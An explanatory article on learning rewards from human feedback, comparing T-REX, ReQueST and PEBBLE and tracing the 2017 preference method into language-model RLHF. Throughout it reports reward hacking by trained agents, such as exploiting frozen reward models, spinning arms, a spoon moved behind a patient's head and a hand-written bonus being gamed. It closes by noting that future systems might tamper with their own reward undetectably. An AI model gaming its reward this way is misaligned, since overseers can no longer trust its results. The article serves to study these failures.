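# Learning Rewards from Human Feedback at ICML, 2019 to 2021: T-REX, ReQueST and PEBBLE

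## Learning a reward from people's judgments

Reward learning uses machine learning to estimate the goal of a task from people's judgments of behavior. Researchers use it when people can recognize what they want but cannot write it as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The goal would have to be written as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows exactly which function, but a person watching can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. Between 2019 and 2021, three papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) addressed this problem with methods named T-REX, ReQueST and PEBBLE. All three cite the 2017 paper. Separate research applied the 2017 method to language models.

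In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as the joint positions of a robot or the last few frames of a video game, and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. It then receives a number called the reward. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory or segment, and training changes the policy to increase the return.

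A programmer normally writes the reward by hand and can easily leave out something people care about. The agent may then score highly through behavior nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. Plain imitation of a human demonstrator needs no hand-written reward, but it requires someone who can perform the task and tends to limit the agent to that person's skill. Reward learning replaces the hand-written reward with a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's judgments to predict the reward.

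### From comparisons to a reward

People struggle to give behavior consistent numerical scores. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons much easier, especially in simulated robot tasks, so they asked people only which of two clips was better. However, the agent needs a number at every step, and each comparison provides only one choice between two clips.

The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Let R(A) and R(B) be the returns that the reward model predicts for segments A and B, each the sum of its outputs over the steps of the segment. The probability that a person prefers A is then

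$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

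summed over all the answers. Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, the reverse if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie.

Suppose the predicted returns are 3 for A and 2 for B. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a probability of 0.73. If the person prefers A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has a size of 0.27 if the person prefers A and 0.73 if they prefer B, so the unexpected answer produces a correction to the network nearly three times as large.

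The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on them. Under the plain formula, one slip on an obvious pair also produces an enormous loss, so they assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, and no single wrong answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

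### The 2017 training loop

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, combined this loss with reinforcement learning in a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records the trajectories.
2. The program picks two segments, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person as clips. The person chooses one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the program drops the pair.
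3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the predicted return, and the loop starts again.

The parts run at the same time, so the agent does not wait for each answer. To choose which two clips to show, the 2017 system trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and favored pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This was a rough way to find informative queries (questions put to a person), and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

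The main tests used benchmark tasks that already had a score. The researchers hid this ground-truth reward from the agent and used it to grade the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers brought the agent close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game score with a comparable algorithm. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to clear the first level from human answers. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The researchers also ran many trials with a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries from the ground-truth reward. Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than the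 program's.

The more telling demonstration had no benchmark score. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 queries and less than an hour of their own time. They saw no clear way to write a reward for this behavior.

When the researchers collected all the human judgments at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early behavior, and its predictions became unreliable as the policy moved away from that behavior.

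Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations by an expert player, which gave the agent a reasonable starting policy and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. To test what happens when people stop answering, they also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted return while the true game score fell. They saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen models, and concluded that a person who keeps answering during training can correct it.

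### Three remaining costs and three papers

That conclusion means somebody must be available for as long as the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues thought the labor cost was modest. They put 5,000 labels at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing, and saw diminishing returns in cutting the number of labels further. Later authors were less satisfied. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, objected that the method needs thousands of labels and constant supervision. Their alternative, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), uses a set of ranked demonstrations collected before training and needs no further human feedback.

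A second problem is that people in the 2017 loop can judge only clips of states the agent has visited, so they cannot label a crash until the agent has crashed. This is harmless in a video game but not in a real car. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues proposed ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, a 2019 preprint that appeared at ICML in 2020. In ReQueST, people judge computer-generated trajectories.

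The third drawback is wasted experience. The algorithms in the 2017 paper learn from the current policy's latest experience and then discard it. Christiano and colleagues chose them because the reward model keeps changing as answers come in, and such algorithms cope well with a changing reward. But these algorithms need a great deal of fresh experience, and Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued in *PEBBLE* that this also puts a large burden on the human teacher. PEBBLE instead uses off-policy learning, which reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy. The criticism applies less to Ibarz and colleagues, whose agent already learned from a store of past steps. They saved those steps without rewards and used the reward model to supply the rewards.

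| | T-REX | ReQueST | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year at ICML | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Authors' institutions | University of Texas at Austin; Preferred Networks | University of California, Berkeley; DeepMind | University of California, Berkeley |
| What people see | A set of demonstrations, possibly all poor | Synthetic trajectories | Two clips of the agent's own behavior |
| What they answer | A ranking from worst to best | Good, neutral or unsafe, for each step | Which clip is better, or a tie |
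| When they answer | Once, before the agent trains | In rounds, before deployment of the agent | At intervals during training |
| How the agent then learns or acts | Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward model | Planning with a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action | Off-policy reinforcement learning, with new rewards for old experience whenever the reward model changes |

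T-REX and PEBBLE both train their reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss given above. ReQueST instead trains a classifier on the three labels and assigns each label a fixed reward, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could also work.

### The relation to language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now best known as a way of training language models, a use that descends directly from the 2017 paper. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explicitly followed Christiano and colleagues, but used passages of text in place of video clips. Labelers read a prompt and picked the best of four continuations, which made better use of the time spent reading the prompt than a choice between two would have. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to four. After the model was fine-tuned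 using 5,000 such choices, people preferred the style of its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 of the labelers' choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked the result, perhaps because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the data, which they had found hard to control when collecting answers during training, and recommended collecting the answers in batches instead.

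In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to having labelers compare two summaries at a time. They trained the labelers closely and released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries.

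*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the procedure from summaries to general requests, producing the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs to compare. Labelers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

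Three parts run through this whole line from 2017: people compare outputs, a reward model trains on their choices with the same kind of loss, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the predicted reward. Other parts changed. A language model receives one reward for a complete response, where the 2017 agent received one at every step. Training also begins from a model that already writes fluent text, and a penalty keeps it close to that starting point. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximize is

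$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's output, π the current policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. A response that the current policy makes far more likely than the starting model did loses part of its reward. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had trained, which guards against the weakness that showed up in Pong.

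Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents the Bradley–Terry version of this loss as the canonical way to train a reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats such a model as a stand-in for human preferences. But human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *RubricHub* (2026) describes a move toward rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and then toward rubrics for tasks with no single correct answer. With a rubric, a language model grades a response against a list of criteria, and a program combines the grades into one number. Training then depends heavily on the quality of the grader, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

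T-REX, ReQueST and PEBBLE are parallel to this line of work. The three language-model papers all cite Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues, but none cites any of the three ICML papers. Some of these omissions are due to timing, since ReQueST and PEBBLE came after Ziegler and colleagues' paper and PEBBLE came after Stiennon and colleagues', but Ouyang and colleagues could have cited all three. Missing citations don't rule out influence, but the shared formula isn't evidence of it, because the formula is decades older than any of these papers and Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modeling to research on ranking search results.

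The one documented connection through people is Jan Leike, who was an author of the 2017 paper, the Atari paper with Ibarz, and ReQueST, and later co-led the InstructGPT team. More recent writing on RLHF does cite some of the ICML work. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, cites PEBBLE.

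## T-REX: learning from ranked, imperfect demonstrations

T-REX is useful when nobody available can perform a task well, but about a dozen attempts have been recorded and someone can say which are better. For example, a beginner might guide a robot's arm through a household chore and do it clumsily every time. Brown and colleagues reasoned that if an agent can infer from these attempts what the beginner was trying to do, it should be able to do it better.

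### Why a ranking can lead past the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. Earlier methods typically search for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. If the demonstrator runs at speed 3, the inferred reward for running at speed 4 can be little or no higher, so an agent trained on it stays near 3. Many different rewards also fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration perfectly because it makes all behavior equally good.

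T-REX learns a reward model whose predicted returns rank the demonstrations in the order the person gave, without assuming that the demonstrations are good. The all-zero reward now fails on every pair because it predicts equal returns. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives each side a probability of one half, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Training can lower the loss only by giving higher-ranked demonstrations higher predicted returns.

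Suppose three runs at speeds 1, 2 and 3 are ranked from worst to best, the reward is w times the speed, and, for simplicity, the loss compares single steps. With w = 0, the losses on the three pairs add up to 2.08. With w = 1, the loss is 0.31 for each pair of neighbors and 0.13 for the slowest against the fastest, or 0.75 in total. The learned reward now increases with speed, so it is 5 at a speed of 5, which no demonstration reached. Reinforcement learning will push the agent toward such speeds as far as its body allows.

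However, the ranking does not guarantee this outcome. A reward that rises up to speed 3 and then levels off would also order the three runs correctly. So would a reward for leaning forward, if the faster runs also lean further, and an agent trained on that reward could tip over without taking a step. Brown and colleagues expected many comparisons between varied demonstrations to keep the network from fitting such accidental correlations, but that helps here only if some faster runs don't lean further than slower ones.

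### The procedure

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, by comparing pairs or by rating each one. T-REX needs only the states, not the demonstrator's actions. Twelve demonstrations give 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs.
2. The program repeatedly picks two demonstrations and cuts a random segment of the same length from each. The segments inherit the ranking of the trajectories they came from. In the Atari experiments this turned 66 pairs into 6,000 training examples, with segments of 50 to 100 observations.
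3. The reward model trains on these examples with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. The agent trains on the predicted reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training policies. The reward model no longer changes.

Some of the labels that segments inherit from their trajectories are wrong, because a segment of the worse trajectory can be better than the one it is compared with. Brown and colleagues accepted this noise in return for more training examples. In video games, though, the errors can be systematic, because the end of a poor game may show more progress than the start of a good one. For Atari, they therefore made sure that the better trajectory's segment started no earlier than the worse one's. This worked better than picking segments at random times, probably in part because it encourages a reward that rises as the game advances.

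The timing rule fails when players can lose progress. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) considers capture the flag, in which a team can end up worse off than it began. The rule never takes the better segment from earlier in the game than the worse one, so the model learns to predict the lowest reward at the start of the game. *SPLASH!* instead compares whole games, with some frames removed, and requires the final state of a lost game to receive less reward than a starting state. Brown and colleagues had also abandoned short segments for the driving game Enduro, because an agent trained on them scored no points. They used 2,000 pairs of full trajectories instead, again with some frames removed.

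The researchers also covered the score and the number of lives on the Atari screen, since a network could otherwise learn to read the score. For the simulated robots, the reward was the average output of five networks plus the benchmark's usual penalty for forceful movements, which did not by itself make the robots move forward.

### Experiments with simulated robots and Atari games

Most of the tests involved no people. The researchers generated demonstrations with copies of PPO agents saved at early stages of training on the ground-truth reward, and in most experiments they ranked the demonstrations by that same reward.

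Three simulated robots had to run as far as possible. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the weakest set of demonstrations ("stage 1") contained the nine worst trajectories, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5. The T-REX agent covered 46.9. It crawled much as the demonstrators did, only faster, and fell far short of the 199 covered by an agent trained with the true reward. On the one-legged Hopper, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and T-REX covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 achieved with the true reward.

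T-REX failed on the four-legged Ant. In stage 2, with 40 demonstrations, the best demonstration covered a distance of 54.6, compared with 7.3 for the T-REX agent and 26.6 for a simple imitation method. Predicted and true returns were less closely related on Ant than on the other two robots.

On Atari, T-REX beat the best of its 12 demonstrations in seven of eight games. The table also includes a test that used human rankings collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

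| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | Accuracy of workers' rankings | T-REX with workers' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
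| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. The system built by Ibarz and colleagues used 3,400 preference labels and far better demonstrations, but T-REX still scored higher in three of the seven games for which both have results. It scored lower in the other four.

The largest improvement was in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid while a snake called Coily gives chase, but this result is also the least informative. The learned reward's predictions matched true scores poorly, yet PPO found a repeatable way to score by luring Coily off the edge, which no demonstration contained. A high game score therefore does not establish that the learned reward matches the game's scoring. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, and the improved score was still a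 loss.

Hero requires the player to find a way through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people. Brown and colleagues blame poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. Crowley and colleagues add that segments from different parts of a long task may show different subtasks, which are hard to compare.

### Tests with people and imperfect rankings

The researchers also took recordings of novice human players in five games and ranked them by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, scoring 20,000 in Video Pinball against the best novice's 4,210. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, against 2,600 for the best novice, and in Ms. Pacman it reached less than half the best novice's score. These two games, like Hero, combine mazes with several competing objectives.

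For the Mechanical Turk test, workers watched pairs of videos of the computer-made demonstrations and chose the better performance. The researchers collected six answers per pair, took the most common one, and dropped ties and pairs on which most workers were unsure. Trained on these rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The rankings were 63% to 88% accurate according to the main text, but the appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the agent learned nothing useful in that game. No experiment in the paper combined human demonstrations with human rankings.

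How many ranking errors T-REX tolerates depends on which pairs are wrong. In a controlled test on Hopper, the researchers swapped neighbors in the true ranking, which mostly misorders runs of similar quality, and performance held up until about 15% of pairs were wrong. On Beam Rider, T-REX still did well when the workers got 37% of the pairs wrong, but it failed on Enduro with a similar error rate.

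In another experiment, the researchers ranked the robot demonstrations without judging them, by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in seven of eight robot test conditions, the same number as with the true ranking. Someone who has recordings of a learner improving may therefore not need anyone to rank them.

### Accurate predictions and failed tasks

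The natural way to check a reward model is to test whether it predicts preferences it was not trained on. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a good result on this test guarantees little. The paper, which Brown co-wrote, followed the same general recipe as T-REX.

One of their tasks was Reacher, in which a simulated two-jointed arm must touch a target. The reward model was trained on 52,326 error-free preferences and predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly. But the agent trained on this learned reward folded its arm and spun, succeeding in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an agent trained on the true reward.

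The reward model caused this failure, which is an example of the "lean forward" problem on a real benchmark. The learning algorithm did find behavior with a high predicted return, 45 compared with 3.4 for the agent trained on the true reward. In the training data, good states happened to have slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at the speeds in the data, but the agent could spin far faster than any arm in the training set, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed everything else in the predicted reward.

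A robot that feeds a patient failed in a similar way. Nearly all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned a reward based on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. So the agent moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% with the true reward.

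A theorem from the T-REX group helps to explain why held-out accuracy offers so little protection. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved that an agent is certain to beat the demonstrator's average if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here J is the expected return under the true reward, π* is the best possible policy and D is the set of demonstrations, so the left side is the demonstrator's room for improvement. ε_Φ measures how far the trained agent's behavior differs from the best policy's, γ is the factor by which future reward is discounted at each step, and ‖ε‖∞ is the reward model's largest error in any state. With γ = 0.99, that largest error is multiplied by 200. The guarantee depends on it even if it occurs at spinning speeds that no demonstration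 contains, but held-out accuracy only measures agreement on behavior like the demonstrations. The condition is sufficient for T-REX to succeed, but not necessary.

Tien and colleagues greatly improved the agent on Reacher by removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds. This did not help the feeding robot, whose misleading input was relevant to the true reward. For a robot that scratches a patient's itch, adding an explicit signal for a completed scratch helped where more data and larger networks had not. Both fixes require the designer to already know what the reward should depend on.

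The more general remedies did worse. A penalty for straying from the training data gave the agent something else to exploit, and performance fell. The researchers also ran 50 rounds of collecting preferences on the latest policy's behavior and retraining the model, but the agent still performed poorly.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, automatically select the trajectory whose place in the ranking would be most informative about the reward, then collect comparisons until they find that place. On a small grid world with lava, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. The evidence of an improvement across their six tasks is modest because they ran each method only five times.

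HalfCheetah was a partial exception in Tien and colleagues' study. With 7,140 or more preferences, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. This result matches those of T-REX, and suggests that success at running is only weak evidence that reward learning will succeed on tasks with several requirements.

### The authors and the successors to T-REX

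When T-REX appeared, Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and Scott Niekum were at the University of Texas at Austin, and Prabhat Nagarajan was at Preferred Networks in Japan. Brown later moved to the University of Utah.

Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) alongside their 2019 theorem. The method needs no human ranking. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. It then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones, records the results, and ranks each recording below those with less noise. Finally, it applies T-REX to the ranked recordings. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration in all but one task, again counting the best of three runs, though its Q*bert score also came from a loophole.

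Unlike T-REX, D-REX requires the demonstrator's actions, and it assumes that more noise means worse behavior. This assumption held closely in the D-REX experiments, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that it may not hold in more complex settings. It also objects that both methods train the agent on a fixed reward, which may be unreliable in states that the demonstrations never reached.

Bayesian REX, presented at ICML a year after T-REX, addresses the fact that many rewards fit the same ranking. Instead of picking one, it draws a large sample of them, with rewards that explain the ranking better appearing more often. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made this fast by training a network to summarize each game state as 64 numbers and then varying only the weights on those numbers. A demonstration's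 return is then

$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau$$

where w is the list of weights and Φ_τ is the sum of the 64-number summaries over the demonstration τ. The program computes Φ_τ once, and testing a new reward takes only a few multiplications. A laptop drew 100,000 rewards from 66 comparisons in about five minutes. Agents trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in all five games tested.

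The sample also gives a pessimistic estimate of a policy's return, which is the value the policy exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out. Its true score was zero, but its average predicted return was 102.5, higher than the 57.6 of a competent policy. Its pessimistic estimate was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the competent policy. In Breakout, the pessimistic estimate wrongly ranked a policy that truly scored 401 below one that never released the ball. The demonstrations had never scored above 32, so they contained no evidence about play at that level. After the researchers added one recording of each policy to the ranking, the estimates were in the right order.

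Other groups have since applied T-REX where an agent cannot practice freely. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), from the game company Electronic Arts, used it to add rewards to stored gameplay and then trained a policy on those records alone. Its headline total over 13 datasets is 1,052, against 1,026 for the true reward, but it takes the best of several ranking sizes for each dataset. With every trajectory ranked, the 12 robot datasets total 960, against 992 for the true reward. Ranking only 5% of the trajectories gives 963, so a small ranking was enough. The rankings came from the true reward, as in most of T-REX's original tests.

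*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (Yang, Lozano and colleagues at IBM, 2026) applied T-REX to language-model agents that diagnose failures in computer systems. A language model graded 819 recorded diagnoses against the known faults, and T-REX converted the resulting ranking into a reward for each step. A policy trained on those rewards then advised the agent on which component to examine next. On average across six test scenarios, this worked better than rewarding only the final answer, imitating the recordings or leaving the agent unaided.

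Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a ranking-based estimate of the T-REX kind can keep a fixed error even when the demonstrations come arbitrarily close to the best behavior. This is a worst-case result that relies on specially constructed datasets. Their alternative method keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best behavior by no more than a stated amount. It also works when demonstrators are equally good at different things and so can't be ranked, but someone has to supply those amounts.

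## ReQueST: asking people about behavior that has not happened

T-REX learns from recorded attempts, and the 2017 method learns from what the agent does during training. Neither method helps when even one mistake is unacceptable and no recording shows that mistake. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), a blog post introducing ReQueST, gives the examples of driving a mobile robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. ReQueST addresses a hard version in which the agent does not know how its surroundings work or which states are dangerous, and can learn about danger only from a person.

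ReQueST generates mistakes in a learned simulator. A person watches a simulated crash and labels it unsafe, so the agent can learn to avoid crashes before it has a real one.

### The procedure

1. The researchers collect trajectories from the real environment. These need no rewards and need not show the task done well. One network learns to generate plausible starting states, and a second, the dynamics model, learns how actions change the state.
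2. The program uses both networks to construct an imaginary trajectory that would be informative to ask about.
3. The person labels each step of it good, neutral or unsafe.
4. An ensemble of classifiers, which are several networks trained for the same job, learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
5. The agent starts work in the real environment using model-predictive control. It tries out many sequences of actions in the dynamics model, adds up the predicted rewards, carries out the first actions of the best sequence, and then plans again.

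For tasks with camera images, the networks use a compressed version of each image, and a decoder turns the imagined states back into pictures for the person to judge.

The classifiers output probabilities, which the program converts into a reward by giving each label a fixed value. In their navigation task, Reddy and colleagues set good to 1, neutral to 0 and unsafe to −10. A state that the ensemble judges 60% likely to be good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe then has a predicted reward of

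$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -0.4$$

Staying in a neutral state earns the agent more reward than entering this one, even though this one is probably good. The person's labels determine which states are dangerous, and the designer decides how much risk to accept. With these values, a state that is certain to be either good or unsafe has a negative reward if its chance of being unsafe exceeds 1 in 11.

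### Four kinds of query

The 2017 method picks its queries from clips the agent has already produced. ReQueST constructs them from scratch by searching for the trajectory τ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a query. p(τ) is the probability the learned models assign to the trajectory, which is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each later step. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the trajectory in the direction that most improves the total.

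The program uses all four choices of J. The examples come from DeepMind's videos of Car Racing, a video game in which a car should cover as much road as possible and stay off the grass.

| J favors | Purpose | Example from Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: the classifiers disagree | Get labels where the reward model knows least | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Find behavior that the model wrongly rates highly | The car follows the road and takes a bend |
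| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of danger | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Novelty: the trajectory is unlike earlier queries | Cover more kinds of states, whatever their predicted reward | The car stands still |

The number λ sets how realistic a query must be. Suppose trajectory A has a J of 2 and a log-probability of −10, while B has a J of 1 and a log-probability of −5. With λ at 0.1, A scores higher, at 1.0 to B's 0.5. With λ at 0.3, B scores higher, at −0.5 to A's −1.0. If λ is too low, the search can drift into states that could never occur, where labels are of little use to the agent. If it is too high, the queries stay close to the recorded data and may never show a crash. The best setting differed between the test domains. The usefulness of each kind of query also varied by domain and with the amount of data collected, so the experiments give no general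 reason to drop any of the four.

### Catching reward hacking before deployment

The navigation task shows most clearly what the queries do. An agent moves around a square that contains a goal region and a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right, near the trap, during the test. An agent that learns by acting in the training environment soon finds the goal and stops exploring, so nobody labels the trap.

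The high-reward queries exposed a different error. Early in training, the reward model had learned that states toward the goal were good, but it had few labels showing where the goal region ended. The first of these queries therefore landed beyond the goal, where the model still predicted a high reward. After the simulated user labeled those states correctly, the next version of the model placed the boundary more accurately. Without that correction, an agent following the predicted reward could have overshot the goal.

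The final reward model detected all the unsafe states in the navigation test, and the agent never crashed. Agents trained with the two baselines, which Reddy and colleagues adapted from earlier methods, failed 75% of the time. In Car Racing, ReQueST's agent also covered more new road and avoided the grass significantly better than the baselines' agents. A third test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to study the queries in a task that involves no sequence of actions.

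The navigation result is weaker evidence than it looks. The task was a sanity check, and the researchers hard-coded the dynamics, so it did not test whether an agent can learn a good enough simulator. They also designed the test to expose what the baselines had missed. ReQueST had no advantage when the agent started from the same kinds of states in training and in the test, so its benefit is in preparing the agent for situations that normal operation rarely reaches.

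In all these experiments, the labels came from a simulated teacher that never tired or misread a blurry picture. This matters more here than in most reward learning because an imperfect network generates the pictures. ReQueST avoids danger while learning the reward, but its dynamics model learned from random actions, and a real car that steers at random will crash. The method as a whole is therefore only as safe as the way the first recordings are collected.

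### A test with people in three dimensions

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, including Legg and Leike, who co-wrote the original paper, addressed both problems in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022). They replaced random exploration with recordings of people told to explore thoroughly and stay safe, and people also gave all the feedback.

The agent sees a simulated arena from a first-person view, and its task is to eat three apples. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total recording about 15,000 trajectories for the dynamics model.

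The feedback took only 10 more hours. Instead of using the three labels, a contractor drew a reward sketch for each clip, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when it came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The program then made another 200 by maximizing or minimizing the predicted reward, so this study did not test the uncertainty and novelty queries.

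| Cliff task | Apples eaten, of 3 | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST with reward sketches | About 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer violations in training than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward | 3 | More than 900 falls before it learned to stay on |
| Random actions | About 1 | Fell in about half of episodes |

Every violation during ReQueST's training came from a contractor's mistake while recording. Rahtz and colleagues made little effort to prevent these mistakes, and they expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. They also removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original. Contractors had marked states near the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to keep away without seeing anyone fall. This is the best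 evidence that ReQueST can teach an agent about a danger that nobody has experienced.

A second version of the arena contained red blocks, and the ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between them. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent got its reward from the model of the contractor's sketches, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task. It still touched the blocks more often than it had gone over the edge in the cliff task, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

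In this setting, an agent trained with the original three labels barely managed to eat one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the classifier had almost no examples of good behavior. A sketch provides information even when the agent only turns toward an apple.

But the sketches made the reward depend on being near an apple, so the best strategy was to walk up to one and stand there. The researchers therefore wrote a bonus by hand, which gave 100 points if the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats an apple and it disappears. This bonus was the only part of the reward that people had written as a formula, and it led to reward hacking again. The agent sometimes collected it by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again.

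### What a person has to recognize

ReQueST relies on people being able to recognize when a state is dangerous or the agent is heading toward danger. Rahtz and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which might interfere with their own reward in ways people cannot detect. Asking more questions would not solve this, because the person would label the harmful behavior as good.

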